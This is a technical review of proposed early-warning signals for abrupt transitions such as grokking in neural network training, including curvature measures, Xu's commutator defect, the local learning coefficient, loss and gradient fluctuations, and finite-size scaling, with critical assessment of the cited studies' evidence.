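In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed that networks routinely reach the upper limit. They computed every gradient over all the training examples, so there was no gradient noise. While the sharpness was below 2/r, it tended to keep rising, which they called progressive sharpening. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, and its sharpness climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time. The loss kept falling smoothly at first and did not spike until about 215 steps later. It then came down again and kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, although classical theory implies that training should have diverged.

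This is a real early warning, because the swings in the weights were growing well before the loss visibly changed. But training recovered from the spike that followed, and the experiment doesn't link the spike to any change in what the network could do.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) later explained the recovery in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, building on earlier work by Damian and others that expands the loss to third order, one order further than the usual analysis. If the weights swing by a distance x to either side of an average position, the ordinary pull towards the middle cancels over a full swing. The third-order term adds about x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness to the average loss gradient, and since training steps go against the gradient, this moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger swings therefore reduce the sharpness,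 lower sharpness lets the swings die down, and progressive sharpening starts again. The central flow is a smooth curve that follows the average position through these cycles, and the loss along it falls steadily. The theory covers only training without batch noise, and it doesn't explain why sharpness rises.

Simpler models reproduce parts of this behaviour. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/r, and also observed bifurcations. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) plots how fluctuations in sharpness change with the learning rate and describes a route to chaos. These bifurcations appear when the researcher changes the learning rate between runs, so they don't imply that anything abrupt will happen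 within a single run.

The edge of stability doesn't indicate when a transition will happen, because the feedback between swings and sharpness holds the network near a bifurcation, often for most of its training. In most theories of tipping points, by contrast, a system near a bifurcation is about to cross it. The network's variance along the steepest direction is high and its autocorrelation there is close to −1 throughout this period, whether or not it ever groks or forms an induction head, so an alarm based on these values would go off early and stay on.

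Sharpness also depends partly on the training settings. When Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began rising and stopped only when the network was back at the edge of stability. Momentum also changes the limit. For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of a Hessian rescaled by Adam's step size for each weight. With a typical momentum of 0.9, no weight decay and a learning rate of r, the limit is 38/r instead of 2/r.

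*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that progressive sharpening occurs only if the level at which sharpness would stabilise is above its starting level and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints (saved copies of a network) from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, trained on that at several learning rates, and looked for the lowest rate at which the weights diverged. At many checkpoints this threshold was close to the learning rate in use, which puts the network at the edge of stability. With small batches, or after the learning rate had dropped far enough, the threshold was well above the rate in use. A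 scheduled change in the learning rate can therefore move a network away from the edge of stability, and a detector could easily misclassify this as a change in what the network is learning.

### Measuring the smallest and largest curvature

A network with 290,000 weights is tiny by current standards, but its Hessian has 84 billion entries. Researchers avoid storing the Hessian by computing Hessian-vector products, which measure how the gradient changes as the weights move slightly in a given direction. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

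The simplest way to get an eigenvalue from these products is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the Hessian and rescales the result. The component along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value grows fastest and eventually dominates. The Lanczos method makes better use of the same products by combining them into a small matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues soon approach those of the Hessian.

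*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains why few people measure curvature in large models. The methods can take hundreds of iterations and may still fail to converge. Fast implementations of attention also often lack the second derivatives normally used to compute Hessian-vector products. Most existing studies therefore use networks of around 10 million weights.

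Their alternative, critical sharpness, takes less computation and needs only the loss. They find the learning rate r at which a step in the direction of the next training step would start to increase the loss, and report 2/r. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then rose through the rest of training. Kalra and his co-authors expected the rise because the learning rate was falling over the same period, which raises the limit.

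However, critical sharpness is unsuitable for detecting softening. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it equals the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. The gradient is small along a softening direction, so that direction contributes almost nothing to the average. Critical sharpness can also change abruptly when the curvature doesn't. In small networks trained without batch noise, Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness rose gradually while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. Their formula suggests that the gradient had turned towards the direction of greatest curvature.

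Softening is difficult to measure even with the full methods. The softening eigenvalue would be the smallest only if all the others were positive, and in real networks some are negative. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout the pretraining of their language models, usually less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. Under the quadratic approximation, any negative eigenvalue makes the weights diverge at every learning rate, but training remained stable. Negative eigenvalues are therefore normal in these networks and can't serve as a warning. The softening eigenvalue would be in the middle of the spectrum, among the many directions that are always nearly flat, where Lanczos is least able to pick out a single value, so a researcher would need to know beforehand which direction mattered.

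Estimating the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue from a single batch biases it downward. Suppose there are two directions, and half the batches have curvatures of 1 and −1 along them while the other half have −1 and 1. The average loss is flat in both directions, yet every batch has a smallest eigenvalue of −1. Cai and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is, on average, never above that of the full Hessian, and report that the gap can be large. A single-batch estimate could therefore fall during training just because the batches had come to differ more from each other. Cai and colleagues instead use a version of power iteration that draws new batches as it runs.

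### Xu's commutator defect

In two papers released in February 2026, Yongzhong Xu made the most direct attempt to use curvature as an early-warning statistic for grokking. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* studies arithmetic modulo 97. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* extends the method to the SCAN command task and to Dyck, in which a network reads a string of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested.

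Both papers rely on the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, Xu takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, goes back, and takes the same steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the first step on A and the first step on B. For small steps, the step size cancels and the defect is approximately

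|H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / (|g_A| |g_B|),

where g_A and H_A are the gradient and Hessian for batch A, and likewise for B. If the loss has no curvature, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. The calculation needs four gradients. Xu repeats it with different batches and takes the median.

Critical slowing down involves softening, which reduces curvature and so, by this formula, would tend to lower the defect. A rising defect is therefore no evidence of a fold, and fits better with a loss whose curvature is increasing. Shrinking gradients can also raise the defect, because the formula has two gradient lengths in the denominator and only one in the numerator. If every gradient shrank to a tenth of its size while the curvature stayed the same, the defect would grow tenfold. Gradients usually do shrink once a network has fitted its training examples, although with common losses the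 curvature shrinks too. A rise in the defect is easier to interpret alongside the gradient lengths.

Xu defines the onset of a rise as the first measurement above both 20 and ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. The arithmetic experiments used transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations. The networks grokked four of these, including addition and multiplication, after 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, but never grokked the other two, which were more complicated. In all 12 runs of the four operations at the main settings, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on unseen examples reached 90%. Xu reports a sign-test probability of about 0.0002 for this result, but the test assumes that the onset was equally likely to come before or after grokking. Any event early in training would pass it, including the moment when the network finishes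 fitting its training examples.

The onset seems to be a weak predictor of when grokking will happen. The table lists runs from the second paper, with three random seeds (starting points) for each setting.

| Task and learning rate | Onset of the defect (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |
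| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 |

Two SCAN runs had an onset at step 1,500 but grokked 12,000 steps apart. In the last row, the run that grokked last had the earliest onset. If Xu measured every 100 steps, as the paper indicates, all three onsets in the third row fall within the measurements used to set the baseline.

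Lead time is the grokking step minus the onset step. Xu emphasises that it grows more than proportionally with the time to grokking, with exponents of 1.27 for arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. At the slowest learning rates, it is over 95% of the time to grokking on SCAN and Dyck. Both results could arise even if the onset contained no information about when a run would grok. If the onset came at step 1,000 in every run, the lead time would be 50% of the time to grokking for a run that grokked at step 2,000 and 99% for one that grokked at step 100,000. A power law fitted to such runs would also have an exponent above 1.

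Lead times also depend on the criterion for grokking. For the runs above, Xu requires at least 98% accuracy at three evaluations in a row, but elsewhere in the same paper dates grokking to the first time accuracy reaches 95%. Using the 95% criterion for the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001 reduces their lead times from between 2,700 and 7,300 steps to between 400 and 1,200.

A larger problem is that the defect also grew in the two arithmetic operations that never grokked, reaching between 30 and 50 times its baseline, far past the tenfold requirement. It grew at least 513-fold in the operations that grokked, but Xu notes that this difference is visible only in retrospect, because the curves for the two groups overlap early on. The defect also showed a comparable acceleration in the four operations that grok when Xu trained them without weight decay, and they did not generalise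 in step with it. The SCAN and Dyck paper reports no false positives among six controls without weight decay, but this means that none of the controls grokked, not that the defect stayed low in them.

There were also missed alarms, including one SCAN run that grokked without any detected onset. Xu trained models on the four operations 72 times across six learning rates, and only 43 runs had both grokking and a detectable onset. At the highest rates the defect peaked at roughly 20 to 60, so the fixed floor of 20 probably prevented some rises from being detected.

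Xu also intervened in training to test whether the defect has a causal role. In the arithmetic task, confining the gradient to the 16 directions in which the weights had moved most prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Weaker versions of the constraint delayed grokking, while equally weak constraints to random directions had almost no effect. This is decent evidence that the weights need to move outside those 16 directions for the network to grok, but the constraint blocks nearly all movement, so it doesn't isolate curvature. Pushing the weights along the commutator direction did not change when the network grokked, even when the pushes were 500 times the size of a gradient step.

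The results for the other tasks are mixed. On Dyck, a single push halved the time to grokking, from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the training budget, while runs with repeated noise grokked at about 8,500 steps. The unmodified runs took 9,500 to 17,500 steps, so the speed-up over the fastest of them is about 11%, though Xu reports it as 32%. The runs in the main SCAN experiment, at the same learning rate, took only 6,500 to 7,200 steps with no intervention. With so few seeds, the apparent speed-up on SCAN could easily be ordinary variation between runs.

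Another signal in the arithmetic paper separates the groups better. Xu took the last ten changes in the weights and measured the gap between the second and third strongest patterns of movement among them. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It shrank in only one of the 12 controls, and that run also grokked, though very late, at step 41,700. However, Xu calculates the decline from the gap's peak to the grokking step, which isn't known in advance.

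In the arithmetic paper, Xu concludes that the defect and two related geometric measures together do not predict which operations will grok, and suggests that local curvature may not be enough to do so. The second paper recommends the defect as a practical monitoring tool. The evidence in both papers fits the first conclusion better. A rise in the defect often precedes grokking, but it also occurs in networks that never grok, and it gives little indication of when grokking will happen.

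### The local learning coefficient

Eigenvalues describe only the quadratic part of the loss, which vanishes in a flat direction. The local learning coefficient can still measure flatness there. Near a minimum, the weight settings with a loss within a small amount e of the lowest value form a region whose volume shrinks as a power of e as e goes to zero. The coefficient is that power. For a single weight x with loss x², the region's width is proportional to the square root of e, so the coefficient is 1/2. It is 1/4 for x⁴ and zero for a flat loss. Lower values mean a more degenerate minimum, where more combinations of weights do equally well.

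Researchers estimate the coefficient by adding noise that moves the weights around their current position, with a quadratic penalty to keep them close. The estimate is the average increase in loss, rescaled. A direction with curvature h contributes h / (2(h + k)), where k depends on the strengths of the penalty and the noise. This contribution is close to 1/2 when h is much larger than k, 1/4 when they are equal, and close to zero when h is much smaller. If the curvature in one direction falls toward zero, the estimate should therefore decrease gradually before the curvature gets there. But one direction can change the total by at most 1/2, and a network that is learning may be gaining curvature in many other directions at the same time.

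Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, tracked the estimate through the training of two small transformers, one of them a language model. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then checked what the network was learning in each stage. The stages matched recognisable changes, including the formation of induction heads, which is good evidence that the coefficient responds to real changes in how a network computes. This does not show that the coefficient gives advance warning, because the coefficient itself defines the stage boundaries and so cannot precede them. A plateau can also be recognised only after the curve has been level for a while.

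A fair test would date the transition independently, for example by how well the attention heads copy repeated patterns, and then check whether the coefficient changed first. Estimating the coefficient for only the weights involved would help keep changes elsewhere in the network from obscuring it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) developed such estimates for individual attention heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, but used them to study how heads come to differ rather than whether the coefficient changes before a transition.

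## Fluctuations and flickering in losses and gradients

Most training code logs the loss at every step, so the easiest way to look for critical slowing down would be to compute the variance and autocorrelation of the logged loss. But much of the fluctuation in this loss can come from the change of batch at each step, and that fluctuation doesn't measure how quickly the network recovers from a perturbation.

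### What a loss series contains

The logged loss mixes the trend from learning, the jitter of the weights around that trend, and the differences between batches, but only the jitter can reveal critical slowing down.

Differences between batches can almost completely hide critical slowing down in the logged loss. For a single direction with a learning rate of 0.1 and constant Gaussian noise of variance v = 1, lowering the curvature from 1 to 0.01 raises the autocorrelation of the loss due to jitter from 0.81 to 0.998, while the standard deviation of that loss barely changes, from 0.037 to 0.035. If batch differences add independent fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.1, jitter accounts for only 11% to 12% of the variance of the logged loss, and the autocorrelation of the logged loss rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. The standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is about 0.045 in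 a window of 500 steps, so even this severe loss of stability would not be visible.

Measuring the loss on the same examples every time keeps their difficulty constant, so only movement of the weights can change the result. The series still has a trend, so it needs detrending. The loss on these examples also has to depend on the direction that is losing stability. Accuracy is a poor substitute for loss because it can stay at 0% or 100% while the underlying probabilities change a lot.

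Training on all the examples at every step would also remove the differences between batches, but it would remove the gradient noise too. Without another source of random disturbances, such as dropout, the weights have nothing to recover from, and any remaining fluctuations have a different cause.

### Tests of windowed statistics

The standard procedure is to compute variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window and test them for a trend before a known transition. No published study seems to have applied it to a training run, which is surprising because the test would require few resources.

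Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) made the closest attempt in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They trained small transformers on modular addition. At every step, they recorded the log-probability that the network gave to the correct answer for each of 100 fixed training examples, and summarised the 100 values by 19 quantiles. Within each window of steps, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next quantiles from the recent ones. Their main statistic, the residual, measures how badly a simplified form of this rule reproduces the quantiles in that window.

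The table gives results for five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. Each rule compares the residual with a baseline from the same run.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times baseline in two successive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

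Because there are so few runs, the 95% interval for the median lead time is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. Wang and colleagues date grokking to the step when test accuracy reaches 99%, so part of the lead time may come after accuracy has started to rise. On another set of seeds, the same middle rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

A network that recovers slowly from small disturbances still follows a linear rule, so its residual should stay low, and a rising residual isn't evidence of slowing down. The eigenvalues of the fitted rule are closer to the theory. With a single variable, the eigenvalue would equal the lag-1 autocorrelation, which slowing would push towards 1. Wang and colleagues compute the eigenvalues but treat them as secondary descriptions and base the alarm on the residual.

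Their most relevant experiment may be one in which they disturbed the networks directly. The same amount of noise caused a deviation about three times as large in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. This is close to a direct test of stability, but a larger deviation over a short period could mean that the network recovers slowly, amplifies disturbances, or is already in the middle of its transition.

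*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also uses a variance statistic. It tracks the number of correct words in a small model's output and measures the dispersion of this count by comparing its variance with its mean. The dispersion has a cusp at epochs 230 to 250. At the same transition, the average length of the correct words rises sharply, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the model learns to spell "you" in full. The cusp therefore coincides with the transition and doesn't give early warning of it.

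### Gradient noise

Gradients provide a second kind of series. Researchers often compare the gradient noise at fixed weights with the average gradient, using either a signal-to-noise ratio or the gradient noise scale of McCandlish and others. The noise scale is S/|G|², where S is the total variance of the gradients of single examples and |G| is the length of the average gradient. The mean squared length of the gradient for a batch of B examples is |G|² + S/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes is enough to estimate S and |G|².

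In theory, a ratio of this kind has an advantage over the variance of the weights. In one direction, the average gradient is hx, and its mean square is h²V. Substituting V = rv/(h(2 − rh)) gives rhv/(2 − rh). If we divide the noise variance v by this, v cancels:

noise-to-signal ratio = (2 − rh)/(rh).

At a learning rate of 0.1, curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give ratios of 19, 199 and 1,999. The ratio rises as the loss flattens even if the noise weakens at the same time, a case in which variance fails as a warning.

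The advantage largely disappears when the ratio covers the whole network. Suppose ten directions each have a curvature of 1, and one of them flattens to 0.01. With constant noise, the overall ratio rises from 19.0 to 21.1. With noise proportional to curvature, it stays at 19.0, because the flattened direction contributes almost nothing to either the noise or the average gradient. A useful measurement would therefore have to track the ratio along the flattening direction alone.

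The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to stability. While a network is still learning, its average gradient includes a steady component, and the ratio rises as that component shrinks. The ratio should fall when a transition begins and the weights start to move consistently again, but that is too late for a warning. With weight decay, the calculation above needs the sum of the loss gradient and the decay term, because the two balance at the resting state and the loss gradient alone isn't zero there.

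The case for gradient variance, signal-to-noise ratio and noise scale as early-warning measures is so far purely theoretical. There seem to be no published measurements that could show whether any of them changes before a training transition or only during it.

### Gradient avalanches

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Ping Wang, 2026) proposes a different gradient statistic, borrowed from a model of earthquakes. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, a second paper by Wang from the same month, extends it to modular addition.

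1. Compute the gradient for a batch and mark as active the 10% of weights with the largest gradients.
2. Connect the weights in an artificial random graph, which has nothing to do with how the network itself is wired.
3. Let each active weight pass on 30% of its gradient, split equally among its neighbours. This may push some of them over the threshold. Repeat for up to 20 rounds.
4. Count all the activations. This is the size of the avalanche. Keep the largest one in each epoch.
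5. Do the same for networks with different numbers of weights, N, and find the power D for which the largest avalanche grows as N to the power D.

D = 1 means that the largest avalanche grows in proportion to the size of the network. Wang also finds this for random, independent gradients, which is unsurprising because the threshold always activates a tenth of the weights at the start.

On addition modulo 59, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards. The networks ranged from 6,635 to 115,003 weights. Over that range, these values imply that before grokking, the largest avalanche per weight was about 40% bigger in the largest network than in the smallest, and afterwards it was about 20% smaller. On the other task, XOR, in which a network learns to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20. XOR has only four possible inputs and Wang trained on all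 of them, so this is an abrupt transition but not grokking in the usual sense.

Wang interprets the two crossings as attraction towards a shared critical state at D = 1. A simpler reading is that D falls on one task and rises on the other, so an observer wouldn't know which change to look for on a third. D also doesn't measure recovery, because the avalanches spread over an artificial graph after the gradients have been copied and so can't show how the network responds to a disturbance. In the original XOR experiments, the redistributed gradients also fed into training. A later control without this feedback changed D by up to 0.14 on modular addition and 0.11 on XOR. Wang regards these changes as small, but 0.14 is more than the distance of either modular addition average from 1.

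The crossing roughly coincides with grokking. On modular addition, D was already down to 0.89 at the grokking step, so it may have crossed slightly earlier, but the time resolution is too coarse to confirm this. Wang rescales each run's time so that grokking falls at zero, and defines the critical window as extending half the time to grokking on either side. The crossing can't be used as an alarm, because it isn't visible in ordinary training time and the rescaling requires knowing when each network grokked.

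*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* claims that D gives an early warning of grokking, because it separated runs that later grokked from runs that didn't 100 to 200 epochs in advance. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 for the runs that grokked and 1.75 for those that didn't. But Wang calculated D by fitting across many networks, after sorting them by their eventual outcome, so it can't be calculated for a single run whose outcome is unknown. The two groups also covered different ranges of network size. And since the fastest networks in the study grokked by epoch 29, some of the runs that grokked may already have done so by epoch 100.

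Wang's other signal on XOR was a 25% rise in how concentrated the weights are in a few large values. This rise clearly coincided with the transition, peaking within 10 epochs of it across 1,000 seeds.

### Early oscillations of the loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues introduced the idea of predicting grokking from loss fluctuations. They noticed that the loss oscillated in networks that later grokked, and asked whether they could tell from the first 400 training steps which settings were worth running to the end. They trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects.

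Notsawo and colleagues mainly measured the spectral energy of the training loss, which sums the strength of its oscillations over all frequencies. For a series with zero mean, this is proportional to the variance, so the method is close to step 3 of the standard procedure, with a single window at the start of training. They filtered out the trend first, which is important because the loss falls steeply in this window and any remaining trend would probably swamp the oscillations. In one of their runs, the network fitted its training examples within 300 steps but reached full validation accuracy only at about step 7,000.

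They computed the energy for a grid of learning rates and weight decays and compared it with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The main evidence is that the two maps looked similar. They report no error rate and note that a correlation in either direction could be informative. They also counted every run that generalised as grokking, even without a long delay.

A bigger concern is that learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the outcome. The oscillation energy might predict the outcome no better than these settings, which a researcher knows before training starts. A stronger test would be to train many seeds at one setting and check whether the runs that oscillate more are the ones that grok. There seems to be no independent replication, although *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) includes the oscillation feature as a baseline in a forecasting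 benchmark.

The oscillations are also unlikely to be critical slowing down. Notsawo and colleagues trained on all the examples at every step, so no gradient noise disturbed the weights. In plain gradient descent, a softening direction doesn't oscillate, because 1 − rh is positive when h is small and the weight returns slowly to the minimum without overshooting.

Momentum makes oscillation possible at low curvature. With the usual momentum of 0.9, a displacement oscillates as it shrinks if rh is above about 0.0026, and shrinks without oscillating if rh is lower. The period is about 20 steps at rh = 0.1 and 71 steps at rh = 0.01, and the swings shrink by about 5% per step at both values. A softening direction would therefore first produce slower oscillations, not stronger ones. Notsawo and colleagues define a measure of average frequency, called Hjorth mobility, that would test this better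 than the energy they used.

### What would count as flickering

To show that a training run flickers between two stable states, a researcher would need to see the network spend long periods near each of two distinct accuracy levels, with little time in between, and return to the old level as well as reach the new one. A jagged accuracy curve alone is not enough. The switches should also depend on noise. Copies of the network that start from the same weights but see different batches should switch at different times, and switching should become rarer with larger batches, which have less noise. A researcher could also save the weights in each state and continue training each copy on all the examples at once. If both states are stable, each copy should stay in its state.

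Notsawo and colleagues link the oscillations they observed to the slingshot effect, which Thilak and others described in 2022. In a slingshot cycle, the weights grow, training becomes unstable, the loss spikes and recovers, and the size of the weights levels off. Thilak and others found that grokking almost always began at the onset of a slingshot and did not happen without one.

The cycles don't seem to be driven by noise, although they look like switching. Notsawo and colleagues saw them at fairly regular intervals while training without batch noise, and they continued after the network had generalised. Between spikes, the gradient was nearly zero and one direction had a very large curvature. This looks much more like the instability at high curvature than like switching between two resting states. When the team limited the length of the gradient, the spikes became smaller and generalisation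 slowed but still happened. The spikes may therefore help the network move through parameter space, but this experiment doesn't show that grokking needs them, because the limit reduced the spikes without removing them.

Accuracy could reach the level that defines grokking, fall back and reach it again. On SCAN, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires 98% accuracy at three evaluations in a row, so its grokking dates don't reveal whether accuracy briefly reached 98% earlier. The full record of evaluations would be a good place to look for flickering, since repeated crossings would suggest that the network loses an ability and regains it.

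Accuracy on whole sequences can exaggerate small changes. Suppose that a SCAN command requires 20 correct actions and that errors are independent. If accuracy on individual actions falls from 99.9% to 99%, accuracy on whole sequences falls from 98% to 82%. A network that fluctuates slightly around a single state could therefore cross a 98% threshold repeatedly. Plotting the loss on the same examples would help distinguish this from real flickering, which should produce two separate levels in the loss as well.

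In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a small network to add modulo 53. At various points in training, they froze the network and tested it 100 times, using dropout to switch off a random 30% of units each time. The variance of test accuracy across the 100 tests was negligible on the plateau, rose quickly as generalisation began, peaked during grokking and then fell to almost zero.

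Salah and Yevick call the rise a precursor, but they report that it starts when generalisation does. Some of the peak is also unavoidable. Accuracy has little room to vary when it is close to 0% or 100% in every test, so its variance must be largest somewhere in between. The results do show that the new ability is fragile at first. At epoch 1,000, even a little dropout reduced test accuracy, while at about epoch 1,500, dropout rates below 20% made hardly any difference. A histogram of the 100 accuracies would be more informative about flickering than their variance. Two separate clusters would suggest that the frozen network sits between two ways of computing its answers, whereas a single broad cluster would only suggest fragility.

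**Hidden states.** In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues divided training into discrete states with a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a system is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. Fitting the model gives estimates of the states and the probabilities of moving between them. Hu and colleagues fitted it to 14 measurements of the weights, such as their average size and spread, from 40 training runs per task, each with a different random seed.

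Training runs on addition modulo 113 took different routes depending on the random seed. Hu and colleagues highlight three runs that all began in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. One moved there directly, one passed through state 2, and the slowest passed through states 5 and 2. The routes differed in how much the size of the weights fell soon after the network had memorised its training examples. It fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on the first transition of the slower ones. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and visiting it is associated with slower convergence.

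None of these routes returns to an earlier state, so they aren't flickering. It also isn't clear that the states are stable. The same method found a chain of several states in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, although learning was smooth and all 40 runs followed the same path. A hidden Markov model will divide a gradual drift into several states if that fits the measurements better than a single state. Hu and colleagues also say they relate complete paths to convergence times and do not forecast convergence from earlier steps.

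Still, the method could help find flickering, because a fitted model directly estimates how often a run returns to a state it has left. A researcher would need to fit it to frequent measurements around a transition and check that the returns depend on noise. Another option is a neural network that Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained on simulated series to recognise flickering. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, it gave a clear signal before the transition in all six test systems and no signal when only the noise changed, but it missed the flickering in two of five real records. Nobody seems to have tried it on a training log.

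## Susceptibility and peaks of variance between runs

A single training run gives only one series of fluctuations, and near a transition there may be too little time to measure them. Researchers can also train the same network many times and measure the variance between runs at each step. If this variance grows before a transition, the networks may be becoming more susceptible, but it also grows when the runs make the same jump at different times. This difference in timing may explain some of the published peaks.

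### How response relates to fluctuation

Suppose that a system in equilibrium visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T is the strength of the noise, which physicists call temperature. A small push f on the order parameter q changes the energy of each state by −fq. Differentiating the average of q with respect to f gives

susceptibility = (variance of q) / T.

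This is the fluctuation-response relation. A weak push can only make some states slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. If q hardly varies between the states the system visits, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average of q.

For a single direction x with curvature h, the energy is hx²/2. A constant push f moves the resting state by f/h, and at temperature T the variance of x is T/h, so the variance is proportional to the response to a push. Under SGD with constant gradient noise and a small learning rate, the variance has the same form, with T = rv/2, where r is the learning rate and v is the variance of the gradient noise. This proportionality fails if the noise weakens as the loss flattens, because the response to a push still grows as 1/h but the variance does not.

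The relation also assumes that the system has had time to visit all the relevant states, so that one copy followed for a long time has the same variance as many copies observed at one moment. Training runs with different random seeds don't meet this condition. Two networks may differ because of their initial weights, and further training may never take one through the other's states. Variance between runs therefore combines lasting differences with the jitter inside each run, and the relation applies only to the jitter.

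### Why the size of the system matters

Many order parameters are averages over many parts. If N independent parts each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 1/N. Physicists therefore multiply the variance of the average by N to get a susceptibility comparable across system sizes. If the parts move together in independent groups of g, the susceptibility is g, so it roughly measures how many parts move together. It can't exceed N, so it can diverge only as N goes to infinity.

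The fold is consistent with this, even though its susceptibility of 1/(2√m) diverges with only one variable, because that formula assumes very weak noise. Averaging over more parts weakens the noise in the average, so an infinitely large system corresponds to one without noise.

Finite-size scaling tests for a critical point by measuring how a peak changes with the size of the system. A simple example is the pitchfork bifurcation in dx/dt = mx − x³, with added noise that contributes variance at a rate of 1/N. The resting state at x = 0 is stable when m is negative and loses stability at m = 0. The table gives N times the variance, calculated from the equilibrium distribution. The last column is for a quantity that is 0 in half of the systems and 1 in the other half.

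| N | Far from the critical point (m = −0.5) | At the critical point (m = 0) | Half at 0, half at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 48 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 478 | 250,000 |

Far from the critical point, the result doesn't depend on N. At the critical point, it grows as the square root of N. It grows fastest in the last column, in proportion to N, even though that case doesn't require a critical point. First-order transitions, which are jumps between two coexisting states, also produce growth in proportion to N. A growing peak is therefore not enough to establish a critical point. Researchers also need to check how fast the peak grows and whether the transition becomes sharper. In the pitchfork, the range of m over which size matters shrinks as 1/√N, so it is ten times narrower in a system 100 times larger.

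It is less clear what N should be for a neural network. It could be the number of weights, the number of training examples or the length of a generated text, and a peak might grow with one of these but not the others.

### Critical points that belong to the data

In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) analyse a classifier simple enough for its critical point to be calculated. Two classes differ along one axis and vary randomly along all the others. When the classes are well separated, the problem is equivalent to training a linear classifier with weights and a bias on N random points in d dimensions, all with the same label. The classifier generalises by relying on the bias, which gives every point the same label. It overfits if all N training points happen to lie on one side of some plane through the origin, because the weights can then also fit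 the labels.

For large N, such a plane almost certainly exists if d/N is above 1/2 and almost certainly doesn't if it is below. The classifier eventually generalises perfectly below this critical ratio, but above it, accuracy on unseen examples never reaches 100%.

The proof relies on Wendel's theorem, which also gives the probability that such a plane exists for finite N. At d/N = 0.48, the probability is 34% for 100 points, 10% for 1,000 and 0.003% for 10,000. At exactly 1/2, it is 50% for any even number of points. If we score each training set as 1 when the plane exists and 0 when it doesn't, the variance between training sets peaks at 0.25 whatever the number of points. However, the range of ratios with an uncertain outcome narrows as 1/√N, which is the sign of a real critical point.

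Just below the critical ratio, training is very slow. The weights approach a finite but very large value, and the classifier generalises only once the bias is large compared with the weights. Late in training, the bias grows as the logarithm of time, so a classifier that needs twice the bias takes roughly the square of the time. In simulations with 40,000 examples, the delay between training accuracy reaching 90% and test accuracy reaching 90% rose steeply as the ratio approached 1/2 from below. A long delay also required strong random variation along the irrelevant axes.

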